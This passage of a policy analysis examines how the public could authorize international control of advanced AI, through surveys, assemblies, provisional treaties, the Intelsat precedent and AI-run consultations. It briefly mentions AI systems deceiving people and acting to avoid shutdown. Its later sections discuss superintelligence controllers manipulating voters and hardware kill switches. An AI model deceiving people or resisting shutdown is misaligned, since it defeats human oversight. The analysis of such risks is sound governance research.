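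Assembly members can refuse a proposal by recommending against it, but the rest of the public can't refuse the members' conclusion unless a referendum or parliamentary vote follows. People outside the assembly also never gave consent that they could later withdraw. Because opinions about AI have shifted so much in two years, a government should not rely for long on one assembly's conclusion. A new assembly before each sunset date could assess whether informed people still supported the halt.

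## Opinion surveys on international control of AI

A polling firm can survey a thousand people about AI in two days, much faster than any government could organise a referendum or an assembly. But people answering an ordinary survey rely on what they already know, without the briefings and discussion that a deliberative poll provides. Most surveys relevant to international control come from the United States. Large majorities of Americans want AI to develop more slowly and under tighter rules. They are less supportive of international arrangements to achieve this, and much less sure whom they would trust to run the most advanced systems.

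### Slower, with more rules

The Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,202 American adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Asked what AI companies in the US should do, 30 percent said they should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent said they should slow down, so 77 percent wanted slower development or a stop. *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, from the Egyptian news site El Balad, adds that 14 percent wanted to keep the present pace and 5 percent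 wanted to speed up.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, published a similar finding in October. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. These answers don't show which remedy people want, since someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might favour a treaty, a tax or no action.

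The Future of Life Institute, which published the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, commissioned a survey with more detailed questions. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", which said that its proponents expected enormous benefits and its critics warned of extreme risks. Afterwards, 64 percent said that nobody should ever develop it, or that nobody should until it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Only 16 percent wanted companies to develop it through normal business or as fast as possible.

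The 64 percent, however, combines the 30 percent of all respondents who said nobody should ever build superhuman AI with the 34 percent who would allow it once it was safe. The statement requires "strong public buy-in" in addition to scientific agreement on safety, but scientific agreement might be enough to win over about a third of Americans, if they believed the scientists. Together with the 16 percent who are already content and another 16 percent whose views were ambiguous, they would make up about two-thirds of the public.

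Support for a ban also depends heavily on the alternative offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters, conducted on 10 and 11 June by the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours stronger federal rules. Voters had to choose between pairs of policies. One policy was a temporary ban on any AI more powerful than today's, to last until research proved such systems safe. The ban beat no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but lost to mandatory safety and security standards by 66 percent to 21.

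The ban was the same both times, so a campaigner could truthfully report that either 63 percent or 21 percent of voters chose it. The lower figure is probably the better guide to the halt treaty's prospects, because a legislature debating the treaty could choose regulation instead. The treaty is also stricter than the ban in the question, since its training limit is below what some existing models needed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise summarizes its September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

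### Treaties and giving up control

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation runs unusual surveys in which respondents read a briefing and arguments for and against a proposal before giving an opinion. In 2024, 81 percent of the Americans it surveyed supported a treaty against autonomous weapons, but that figure has since fallen to 74 percent. The drop is larger than chance would normally produce between two national samples, though support remains very high. Despite this support, the US government has opposed further UN talks on such weapons.

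A weapon that selects its own targets is easier to picture than superintelligence, and banning it would not close any American company. Support for international work on AI in general is weaker. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55 percent supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26 percent opposed it. Of the fifteen measures the institute compared by party, this had the least support among both Democrats and Republicans. Since the question concerned allies, a treaty with China would presumably have less support.

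The clearest test of how mentioning control affects support for international cooperation is a poll for Fathom, an American nonprofit that works on AI governance. Forbes Tate Partners surveyed 2,036 people online between 29 January and 4 February, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). In Fathom's *AI Governance*, 83 percent supported slowing AGI development until people understand the risks better. Axios reports that 47 percent supported international cooperation, but only 34 percent did when it would require the US to cede control.

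Yet in another question from the same survey, 49 percent preferred international coordination on AGI to the US keeping full control of its AI, while 41 percent preferred full control. A country that does not keep full control has given some of it up, so the two questions describe nearly the same arrangement. The difference between 49 and 34 percent comes mostly from Fathom's wording, because "coordination" sounds more voluntary than "ceding control."

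Honest supporters of either proposal for centralized control would have to present it in the less popular way. The halt treaty would let inspectors into American data centres and give China an equal seat on the council. Forethought's project would require much less of Americans, since the US could pass most decisions alone. A president could truthfully tell them that they were gaining control over other countries' AI. If the public cares mainly about who is in control, Forethought's plan would win public support in the US more easily, although it is the less representative of the two.

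Fathom's respondents accepted some drawbacks. Accountability for harm still had 87 percent support when the question added that it would expose companies to liability, and verification had 86 percent when the question added that it might slow innovation. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* found in April 2026 that a majority of American voters would choose stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead in AI. People seem readier to accept a slower American industry than to give other countries a say in how it works. This explanation for the surveys' differing results is a guess, because they used different samples and questions.

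### Who should run it

In March and April 2025, the research organisation RAND asked 2,000 American adults whom they would put in charge. It surveyed them through its American Life Panel, a standing group of respondents, and weighted the answers to match the population. RAND initiated the survey and funded it with its own income and philanthropic gifts, and it doesn't campaign on AI.

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, analysed the answers. Respondents first rated how important it was for a "responsible entity" to monitor and oversee the most capable AI. On a ten-point scale, 48 percent gave it a 10 and 78 percent gave it at least a 6. The wording made agreement easy, because it described the overseer favourably. The next question, about increasingly capable AI systems, was "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" The options were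 private firms, the US government, a foreign government, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above".

More people chose "none of the above" than any other answer. Among those who named an institution, more than half picked either the multinational or the public-private partnership. Sargent and colleagues conclude from this that Americans preferred these partnerships and that many trust international bodies to oversee AI.

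That conclusion overstates support for international control. "None of the above" beat every other answer, so fewer than half of all respondents chose a multinational partnership, and probably far fewer, since several other options also took a share. Adding the responses for a public-private partnership doesn't show more support for international control, because such a partnership could be entirely American. The question was also about operating AI, so the answers are relevant to Forethought's project but are weak evidence about support for the halt treaty, whose inspectors would not run any advanced AI themselves.

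Sargent and colleagues read "none of the above" as having no opinion or preferring not to answer. If they are right, many Americans might come to accept an international body once they had heard of one. But someone who distrusts everyone on the list would naturally give the same answer. When Bryson Gillette asked whom people trusted most for guidance on AI safety, one in five said they trusted nobody. The "none of the above" answers don't separate the two groups, which matters for authorization because a treaty's supporters would need to persuade them in different ways.

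The paper's regression shows who leans towards international control. It compares each answer with "none of the above" while holding other traits constant. Each extra point people gave to the importance of monitoring AI multiplied their odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 1.23, so a five-point difference nearly tripled the odds. Concern about Chinese leadership in AI made no significant difference to that choice, but each point of concern raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14 percent. The people most worried about AI and the people most worried about China were therefore drawn to different institutions, though many people are worried about both.

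Other surveys find the same uncertainty. In a Fox News poll reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), eight in ten registered voters wanted a careful approach to AI, while two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China. There was little agreement among voters on who should regulate AI. A report by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, 2019) found that Americans most trusted the US military and universities to build AI, and trusted tech companies and nongovernmental organisations more than the government to manage it.

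Polls differ on how much the public trusts companies on AI. Fathom found that 61 percent trusted tech companies to lead on AI, compared with 71 percent for independent experts, 51 percent for federal agencies and 37 percent for elected officials. In September the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Opinion may have worsened between the two polls, but people may also think better of a company whose products they use than of the person who runs it.

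The Future of Life Institute surveyed people on who should decide whether and how anyone develops superhuman AI. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ranked in the top three, and the companies ranked fourth. This is the most encouraging result for supporters of an international body, but no international scientific organisation has the power respondents wanted such organisations to have. The UN's scientific panel on AI can only describe the evidence. Respondents presumably pictured impartial experts. Anyone creating such an organisation would have to decide who appoints the experts, who pays them and what happens when a government ignores them, and each decision would lose some support.

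The next table puts the American results together. The samples and wordings differ, so small gaps between rows mean little.

| What people supported | Survey | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent safety standards, even if AI slows down | Quinnipiac University Poll | 86% |
| Slowing AGI until people understand the risks better | Fathom | 83% |
| A treaty against autonomous weapons | University of Maryland | 74% |
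| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, rather than no regulation | AI Policy Institute | 63% |
| Coordinating with allies on AI standards | AI Policy Institute | 55% |
| International cooperation | Axios, on Fathom's survey | 47% |
| International cooperation if the US must cede control | Axios, on Fathom's survey | 34% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, rather than mandatory standards | AI Policy Institute | 21% |
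| Any single institution to operate the most capable AI | Sargent and colleagues | Under 50% |

### Outside the United States

Most of the people an international body would govern are not American. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. About 45 percent of the world's people live in those seven countries. The survey company Dynata recruited at least 2,000 people in each country from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education.

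The two political scientists used a conjoint experiment, in which each respondent chose between proposals for regulating AI in nine pairs, three pairs each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in three ways: whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. A respondent might have to choose between national safety rules written by a government and international rules for innovation written by companies. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate the average effect of each one on people's choices.

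Safety mattered most to respondents, who chose proposals aimed at safety 12 points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They also preferred international rules to national ones, but only by roughly three points. Lundgren and Tallberg describe dominant regulatory approaches as systematically misaligned with what citizens want. Their case is good on safety but much weaker on international regulation, although the preference for international rules was stronger for military AI.

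Preferences also differed by country. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international regulation, Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans showed no clear preference. International rules therefore appealed least to people in China and the United States, the two countries without which a halt would have little point. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people's views reflect their country's competitive position, as they do on trade. If so, support for international control would tend to be highest in countries whose governments have the least to give up.

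The experiment tested support for international rules, not for an international body. Rules that each country applied through its own regulator would count as international, as would an inspectorate run by the United States and China. Respondents who had agreed more strongly, earlier in the survey, that their country should work with others on global problems even if it loses some sovereignty also leaned more towards international AI rules, so people appear to have roughly understood what was at stake.

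Online panels are less representative in poorer countries. A quota can ensure the right number of women or older people in India, but everyone in the panel has an internet connection and signed up to answer surveys. In China, some respondents may also have hesitated to say they preferred foreign rules to their government's. The Chinese result is still useful because few other mechanisms reach Chinese people directly.

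Around four in ten Americans think it is extremely or very important that their country lead the world in AI, according to Pew Research Center (2026). In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, India, Brazil and Mexico, whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. Across these countries, a median of 55 percent trusted their own government, 53 percent the European Union, 37 percent the US and 27 percent China. The halt treaty would begin with a council made up of the US and China, the two least trusted of the four. People might trust two rivals watching each other more than either alone, but Pew didn't ask about this.

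The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG ran a larger survey, of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, in late 2024 and early 2025. About three-quarters of respondents wanted international laws on AI. Respondents could support more than one approach, and large majorities also wanted national regulation and joint regulation by governments and industry. A comparison with the three-point gap in Lundgren and Tallberg suggests that letting people support every option produces much higher figures than making them choose.

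### Experiments on world government

In an experiment published in 2024, Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli tested what makes people accept a powerful global body. They asked more than 42,000 people in 17 countries about a world government and randomly varied its description. Some respondents heard only that it would be a world government, while others heard that it would be democratic, that it would deal with global issues such as climate change, or both. Support rose when the description included democracy and a limited purpose. Most people supported a world government with both features in nearly every country, with the US as the main exception.

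In an earlier conjoint experiment, published in 2022, Ghassim, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Luis Cabrera showed people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the US different possible designs for the United Nations. On average, respondents preferred designs that kept or increased the organisation's authority over member states.

Neither experiment was about AI, but they suggest that a body's design affects its support, and that a pollster's description of it can determine whether most people are for or against it. The halt treaty has a limited purpose but lacks democratic control, at least as ordinary people would understand it, since nobody outside the two governments would elect or remove the council. Forethought's project would also lack democratic control for most of the world's people, and its purpose is much broader. A survey that described either as "a democratic body to keep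 AI safe" would probably get a favourable answer, but that answer would not show support for the actual proposal.

A democratic body is also much easier to describe than to build. Ghassim and Pauli's respondents did not have to decide whether votes in China would be free, or whether a country should have to obey a majority in other countries. The four European votes on the EU constitution showed that people can support a common project and still disagree about which majority should decide.

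### How much an answer tells

Pollsters have to ask about AI in terms that many respondents have rarely thought about. The Future of Life Institute's survey tested adults' knowledge of what AI can already do. Twenty-four percent answered at least 12 of the questions correctly, 61 percent answered 8 to 11, and 15 percent answered fewer than 8. Just under half knew that AI systems can deceive people, and fewer knew that these systems can act to avoid being shut down.

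People who scored well were more cautious about superhuman AI, with 72 percent "not bought in" to it, compared with 49 percent of low scorers. Low scorers most often wanted technology companies to decide whether to build it. These results are only weak evidence that public opposition would grow as people learned more, because the test counts knowing about deception and resistance to shutdown as knowledge, so people who already worry about those dangers score higher. In Stanford's deliberative polls, people who learned about AI's uses became more positive about it, so opinion probably depends more on which facts people learn than on how many.

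Some answers suggest that respondents misread the question or agreed with whatever they were shown. When the Future of Life Institute's pollsters listed possible human extinction as a reason against developing superhuman AI, 66 percent called it a good reason and 23 percent called it a bad one. Some of the 23 percent may have thought extinction too unlikely to count, but others probably rated the outcome instead of the argument. Among people who work in AI and machine learning, 52 percent supported unrestricted development, and an even larger share supported heavily regulated development. The two shares add up to more than 100 percent, so some respondents must have supported both.

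The choice of scale also affects poll results. When five American pollsters asked how important it was for the country to compete or lead in AI, their figures ranged from around 40 percent to 79 percent.

| Survey | What counted as support | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup | Important that the US have more advanced AI than other countries | 79% |
| RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) | At least 6 out of 10 for the importance of US leadership | 72% |
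| El Balad, on the Quinnipiac survey | Important to keep competing with China | 69% |
| Los Angeles Times, on the AP-NORC survey | "Extremely" or "very" important to compete with China | Just under half |
| Pew Research Center | "Extremely" or "very" important that the US lead | Around 40% |

The 39-point gap between these surveys probably does not reflect an equally large change in public opinion. The two lowest figures count only people who chose one of the strongest answers, while the higher ones include milder agreement. In Pew Research Center's survey, only 22 percent said that leading was not too important or not important at all, so most of the remaining respondents gave an answer in the middle. Advocates can choose the figure that suits them, such as 79 percent for a politician who wants to show that Americans demand victory over China or 40 percent for a treaty campaigner.

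Both sides of the argument can cite the Quinnipiac survey. According to El Balad, 81 percent said that safety should come before staying ahead in the innovation race, and 69 percent said it was important for the US to keep competing with China on AI. These shares add up to 150 percent, so at least half of the respondents must have said both. Gallup's results were similar. Only 9 percent wanted the government to develop AI as fast as possible at the expense of safety rules, while 79 percent wanted American AI to be more advanced than everyone else's.

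These answers can be consistent, since someone can value safety more and still care about the competition. But they don't show what respondents would think of a halt. A halt would put safety first, as 81 percent wanted, and would also stop the competition by agreement while the US was ahead. Some of the 69 percent might consider that a good time to stop, while others might think it threw away a lead. To find out, a pollster would have to describe the treaty, including its inspectors, its ban on research and China's seat on the council.

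Survey respondents who endorsed an AI treaty would not lose a job at a chip company or pay for inspectors by answering yes, and they would not have heard a campaign against the treaty. Such a campaign helped defeat Ireland's 2011 proposal on parliamentary inquiries, which had been popular, and opponents of an AI treaty would have far more money.

### The sponsors

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence and released its survey to support that campaign. The AI Policy Institute wants stronger regulation. Fathom is funded by philanthropists and takes no money from AI companies or other corporations, but it argues for giving independent experts a larger role in overseeing AI, so its finding that the public trusts independent experts most supports its own proposal. KPMG sells advice about AI to companies. The universities, RAND, Pew, Gallup and the news organisations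 have no comparable campaign.

The campaigners' figures are in line with those from other surveys. The 64 percent who were "not bought in" in the Future of Life Institute's survey is lower than the 77 percent in the Quinnipiac survey who wanted to stop or slow down, though the questions differ. Sponsors seem to matter more in what they ask and how they describe the options. The AI Policy Institute told respondents that mandatory standards would include guardrails against bioweapons and loss of human control, while the option without regulation placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users. This made the standards sound sensible and the alternative reckless. To its credit, the institute also published the question on which its respondents rejected a ban, along with the full wording of every question.

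A fairer survey on the halt treaty could borrow from South Korea's reactor deliberation and have supporters and opponents each write a description of the treaty. A pollster with no stake in the result could then show each description to a random half of the sample. The difference in support between the two halves would measure how much people's answers depended on who described the treaty. Majority support among those who read the opponents' description would be strong evidence that the public favors the treaty.

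### Surveys and the four questions

Surveys can reach people in more countries than a referendum could, including people whose governments do not let them vote freely. But online panels miss people without internet access, and Kenya was not among the seven countries that Lundgren and Tallberg studied. The computer scientist in Nairobi could have taken part in the 25-country survey on trust, but her chance of selection was tiny. A good sample accurately reflects the views of people who weren't surveyed, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to anything.

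Surveys do not bind governments. In the AP-NORC survey, 67 percent of American adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times, but he still opposes international regulation. Surveys can still affect which treaties a government considers signing, because politicians may pay attention to them before an election.

Opinion surveys can be done quickly. Quinnipiac finished its interviews on 27 September and published the results on 30 September. The AI Policy Institute did its fieldwork in two days. An academic survey in seven countries took longer, with interviews in December 2025 and a paper in July 2026, but even at that pace there would be time for several rounds before the end of 2028. Governments negotiating a halt could test different voting rules or sunset dates on samples in dozens of countries and drop the provisions that people objected to most. Repeating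 the same questions every year for five or twenty years would show whether support lasted.

People can refuse in a survey only by picking an answer that somebody else wrote, and nobody has to act on it. In the RAND survey, the closest option to a general refusal was "none of the above", which the researchers treated as a lack of opinion. Nobody has to act when people withdraw their support, either. Support for the treaty against autonomous weapons fell by seven points, but if such a treaty had been in force, it would have continued as before. A halt treaty could give surveys some weight by requiring a review whenever support fell below a set level in several member countries. Its drafters would have to fix the wording of the question in advance, because whoever could change it could probably move the result across that level.

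## Acting on partial authorization and completing it later

Surveys can show what people want but cannot give anyone legal authority, and most of the procedures that can would take until after the end of 2028. Some proposals therefore start with whatever governments can agree on quickly and leave the rest for later. This is defensible only if the people asked later can still say no. Governments have two legal tools for starting early, provisional application and sunset clauses. They have also once started with a partial agreement and completed it later, when they set up the satellite organisation that Forethought used as its model.

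### Applying a treaty before ratification

A government that signs a treaty can agree to apply it at once, while its parliament is still deciding whether to approve it. Article 25 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the rules for other treaties, lets states provisionally apply all or part of a treaty if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. Unless they have agreed otherwise, a state can stop by telling the others that it does not intend to join. Until then the obligations bind it, as the UN's International Law Commission confirmed in 2021.

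The best-known case, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, is older than the convention. In October 1947, 23 countries settled the agreement, which they expected to become part of a new International Trade Organization. Eight governments, including those of the US and Britain, applied it provisionally from 1 January 1948. The US Congress never voted on the organisation's charter, and in 1950 the Truman administration stopped asking it to. In several trade laws, Congress said it neither approved nor disapproved the agreement. The agreement stayed provisional for 47 years, until the World Trade Organization took over in 1995.

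Any government could have left on 60 days' notice, but the arrangement worked well enough that few saw a reason to leave or to complete its authorization. If no catastrophe occurred, a provisional halt on AI could likewise last without legislatures ever approving it.

Provisional application also cannot give a government powers it lacks at home. A US president could provisionally apply export controls under existing law, or open federal data centres to inspectors, but a ban on private training runs would need an act of Congress. China's leaders could probably impose the whole treaty on their companies at once. A halt that both governments applied provisionally might therefore bind Chinese companies before American ones, which Beijing would be very unlikely to accept.

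### Making a power expire

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The US Congress attached one to parts of the Patriot Act, which it passed 45 days after the September 11 attacks. One of those parts, Section 215, let the FBI demand business records with a secret court's approval, and was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress renewed it several times. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using the section to collect the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk. When the section next came up for renewal, in June 2015, its defenders could not win a vote in time, and it lapsed for a day. Congress then renewed it with changes that ended the bulk collection. In March 2020 the House and Senate failed to agree on another renewal, and the section lapsed again, although agents could still use it in investigations they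 had already begun.

Under the sunset clause, the programme would end unless a majority voted to renew it, so opponents did not need a majority to end it. But the clause had little effect for 12 years, while most of the public and many legislators did not know what was being renewed. A sunset clause in an AI treaty would be just as weak if the council kept its inspections secret.

Expiry is more dangerous when it ends a restraint. A project whose licence to build superintelligence expired would have to stop, but the expiry of a halt would let everyone else start. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in February 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. The two governments used the extension, and the treaty ended in February 2026 with no successor. Drafters of a halt could reduce this risk by ending the council's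 other powers on the sunset date but keeping the limits on training for one more year, which would give governments time to negotiate before anyone could legally race.

### Intelsat's two settlements

In August 1962 Congress authorized Comsat, a private company, to build a worldwide satellite network with other countries. The US government had the technology and wanted a quick success in the space race. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the US kept the UN and developing countries out of the talks, partly because they would have favoured one vote per country. The US negotiated instead with western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia, and together they had an interim agreement ready in August 1964.

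That agreement needed only two governments to sign without reservation, so it took effect on the day it opened for signature. Its text (*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, UK Treaty Series, 1966) allowed any member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, to join. Each country's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, which gave the US about 60 percent. Later members could together hold at most 17 percent, which kept the American share above half. On fourteen kinds of important decision, such as budgets and the choice of satellites, the US also needed the support of members holding another 12.5 percent. The Soviet Union could have joined too, but according to Shifflet's *An Historical Analysis of the Relationship Between Comsat and INTELSAT* (1985), it would have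 received only about 1.5 percent and chose to build its own system.

The Europeans accepted these terms on condition that they were temporary. The agreement required its governing committee to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969 and the US to call a conference within three months of those recommendations. The parties aimed to have a new agreement in force by 1 January 1970. The new agreement would have to be open to every member of the telecommunications agency and give every party a chance to contribute to general policy.

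The conference opened in February 1969. Abbott Washburn, the American who chaired the later stages, recalls in COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that the talks took 27 months. Japan and Australia put together the compromise that broke the deadlock, and delegates approved the final text in May 1971 by 73 votes to none. It took effect on 12 February 1973, three years late.

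| | Interim agreement, from 1964 | Definitive agreement, from 1973 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who could join | Any member of the International Telecommunication Union | The same |
| American vote | About 60% at first, never below 50.5% | At most 40% on the board |
| One vote per country | In no body | In the Assembly of Parties |
| Who ran the system | Comsat | Comsat until 1979, then Intelsat's own staff |
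| How it could end | Only when a permanent agreement replaced it | No fixed date |

So the later settlement did reduce the American share, and it also ended the guaranteed US veto. Under the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), important board decisions could pass with two-thirds of the votes, which the US could still prevent with 40 percent, or with the support of all but three board members, whatever their shares. The US therefore needed three allies to be sure of blocking a decision. The Netherlands, Italy and West Germany did not ratify the new agreement until the middle of 1973, but they applied it provisionally and counted as full parties in the meantime.

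Washburn credits Comsat's managers with seeing that an organisation with so many members could not remain American. Shifflet gives more weight to outside pressure. European countries had put up 28 percent of the capital but were getting less than 4 percent of the money Intelsat spent, by European industry's count. France and West Germany were developing a regional satellite system, and the Soviet system was another alternative. Both explanations are probably right, but Washburn was defending his own agreement, and Comsat's managers had good reason to compromise once their largest customers could leave.

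The US had less reason to hurry because the interim agreement had no expiry date, so it kept its majority for as long as the talks lasted. Some observers at the time suspected Comsat of stalling, according to Shifflet. If the agreement had included a sunset clause, delay would have hurt the US.

### What an AGI project would change

Intelsat is good evidence that a powerful country will sign a quick deal that promises others more influence later, and that it may keep the promise. Intelsat went from a domestic law to an international agreement in two years, and the permanent agreement took effect eight and a half years after that. No country held a public vote at either stage, so the process completed only the consent of governments.

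A satellite network also gave nobody decisive power. A country that quarrelled with Intelsat might have had worse telephone service, but it kept its army, its economy and the ability to launch or rent another satellite. Forethought itself notes that in 1964 all the parties expected the American lead to shrink, so the US could trade influence it would probably lose anyway for control over the early decisions. If an AGI project made the American lead grow, the US would give up far more by keeping its word.

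Forethought's plan would also remove the pressure that worked on Comsat, because it bans members from training frontier models outside the project. Germany could have started a rival satellite system if it was dissatisfied, but to start a rival AI project it would have to break the treaty and begin years behind.

The deadline for the permanent settlement is also a problem, because it could fall as late as five years after AGI. If AI improved itself quickly in that time, most of the world would be negotiating with a project that already had superintelligence. It would be much safer to set the deadline before the project could reach superintelligence. The project could start with a ceiling on its own training runs and raise it only after the wider group of countries had agreed on permanent terms. The founders would then have a reason to finish the talks, because delay would hold them back.

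Forethought has sketched another staged design that puts the negotiation earlier. When AI crossed certain capability thresholds, the US would pause frontier development for a month and bring other countries together to draft treaties. Forethought is unsure whether enforcement would work. A month is also very short. The San Francisco conference needed two months to finish the UN Charter even though it started from the main powers' draft, so the pause would be useful only for choosing among existing texts.

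### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore's August 2026 plan phases in the public's involvement rather than the government's. She would prefer a global process held in person over several years, but doubts there is time. So she wants to start with AI companies, because they have two-way contact with more people than any government or broadcaster ever has. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June, by OpenAI's count, and Meta AI and Google's Gemini each have roughly as many.

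The companies' models would ask users what, if anything, they want AI to do for them, what it should never do, and who should govern it. Within months, the models would turn the answers into a short interim statement of what a large part of humanity wants. They could also report results by region to keep disagreements visible. People would then discuss the draft with one another online, helped by AI facilitators, and correct it. Finally, countries would hold their own citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, and send the results to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. If time ran out, the latest version would stand.

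Landemore compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners invoke. The UN General Assembly adopted the declaration in 1948, and the two treaties that made its contents binding took effect 28 years later, in 1976, a longer wait than even the twenty-year deadline would allow.

She expects countries to come under pressure faster because those that refused could lose access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips. The penalty would work, but only the few countries that control the chips could impose it, and a poor country that joined to avoid it would not be consenting very freely. The text would also contain only principles for AI, not a mandate for inspectors or a project. Negotiators could still attach these principles to a treaty and let people challenge the council for violating them.

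### What consultation through AI models has shown

Anthropic has tried two parts of the fast stage. In 2023 it used public input from about 1,000 people, all Americans, to produce a working model. In 2025 an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users how they use AI and what they hope it will do for them. Landemore reports that the interviews took one week and that the users came from 159 countries and spoke 70 languages.

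The interviews are strong evidence that this method is fast and can reach many people. They reached more people than any survey discussed so far, and a conversation lets people raise points that a pollster did not list. They are much weaker evidence about authorization, since asking users about their hopes for a product is easier than asking the public whether to stop building it. Nobody has yet shown that AI interviews can produce a text, accepted by people in many countries, on who should control superintelligence.

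The people who answer would also differ from other adults. A random sample of 81,000 of the world's adults would have a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point, but Claude's users are self-selected, and surveying more of them doesn't correct for that. Suppose a billion AI users all answered and 60 percent favoured an AGI project, while only 40 percent of the other 4.8 billion adults did. The consultation would report a clear majority in favour, although overall support was about 43 percent. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not officially available in China, so Chinese companies would have to run the consultation there, under a government that could decide what they asked.

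Landemore admits that such a document would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion and kept the constitutions. This shows that a flawed start can be fixed, but American women lived under the founders' laws for more than 130 years before they won a constitutional right to vote. People left out of an AI consultation could gain a say later only if the first version had not already settled the matter.

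Company control is a harder problem, because the companies would choose the wording, run the interviews and summarize the answers, including answers from people who wanted to shut them down. Landemore proposes having models from several companies work out the text together, which would leave a record of the models' disagreements, and having the UN convene the final assembly. She recognizes that a few companies would still control all the models. Those companies may agree on the most important point, since none wants the public to conclude that it should stop. Outsiders could check the summaries if the companies published the anonymized answers and independent researchers coded a random sample by hand.

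The companies also have to stay interested. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of gathering public input on AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, complains that it never came close to what OpenAI's reach would allow.

The models would also bias the result. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or more individualist than any society. A model that summarized a million answers from Nigeria could leave out the religious ones without anyone noticing. Landemore relies on regional reports and later discussions among people to catch this. Regional reports would help only if the summaries within each region were accurate, so the discussions are the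 real safeguard, and they are slower.

### When a later refusal comes too late

All these plans face the objection that a public vote cannot constrain a body that has already gained decisive power. A vote restrains a government because courts, officials, soldiers and other countries will act on the result. A group that controlled superintelligence might not need any of them. It could ignore a vote against it, or use its AI systems to shape what voters read until they approved.

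Refusing could become much harder even if the people in charge were honest. After five years, the project might run hospitals and power grids in dozens of countries, and its members would have closed their own laboratories. Voters would then be choosing between the project and chaos, a far worse choice than they would have had at the start. By contrast, Intelsat's members could negotiate seriously because a satellite system without Comsat was a realistic option.

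The objection is much weaker against the halt treaty, because its council would have no superintelligence and its members could resume training, if anything too easily. But a later vote can't undo everything a halt does. If the computer scientist in Nairobi had to stop working in her field in 2028, a vote in the Kenyan parliament in 2030 would not restore the two years of work she had lost.

Defenders of starting early can reply that otherwise a company will reach superintelligence with no public authorization. If they are right, some consent is better than none, even for a project to build superintelligence. But that argument doesn't justify making the start irreversible.

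### Keeping refusal possible

A public refusal has force if the project stops without anyone having to defeat it. A legal sunset clause is not enough, because a project that ignored a vote could also ignore an expiry date, so the chips themselves would have to stop working. Scher and Thiergart propose attaching tamper-resistant processors to AI chips, and these could in principle also shut a chip down unless it received a new code every few months. Nobody has shown that such a device could resist a government that physically held the chips, let alone a superintelligence.

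Forethought wants to spread physical control of the project by placing half of its computing power outside the US, giving all nine founding countries kill switches, and encrypting the model weights so that only two-thirds of the founders acting together could unlock them. MacAskill (2026), in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a forum post of the same plan, suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard method in cryptography. If six of the nine countries are needed, the method uses a random curve (a polynomial of degree five) that crosses the vertical axis at the key to the weights. Each country receives one point on the curve. Six points determine the curve and therefore the key, while five points leave every possible key equally likely. Any four countries could therefore keep the weights locked by refusing to share their points.

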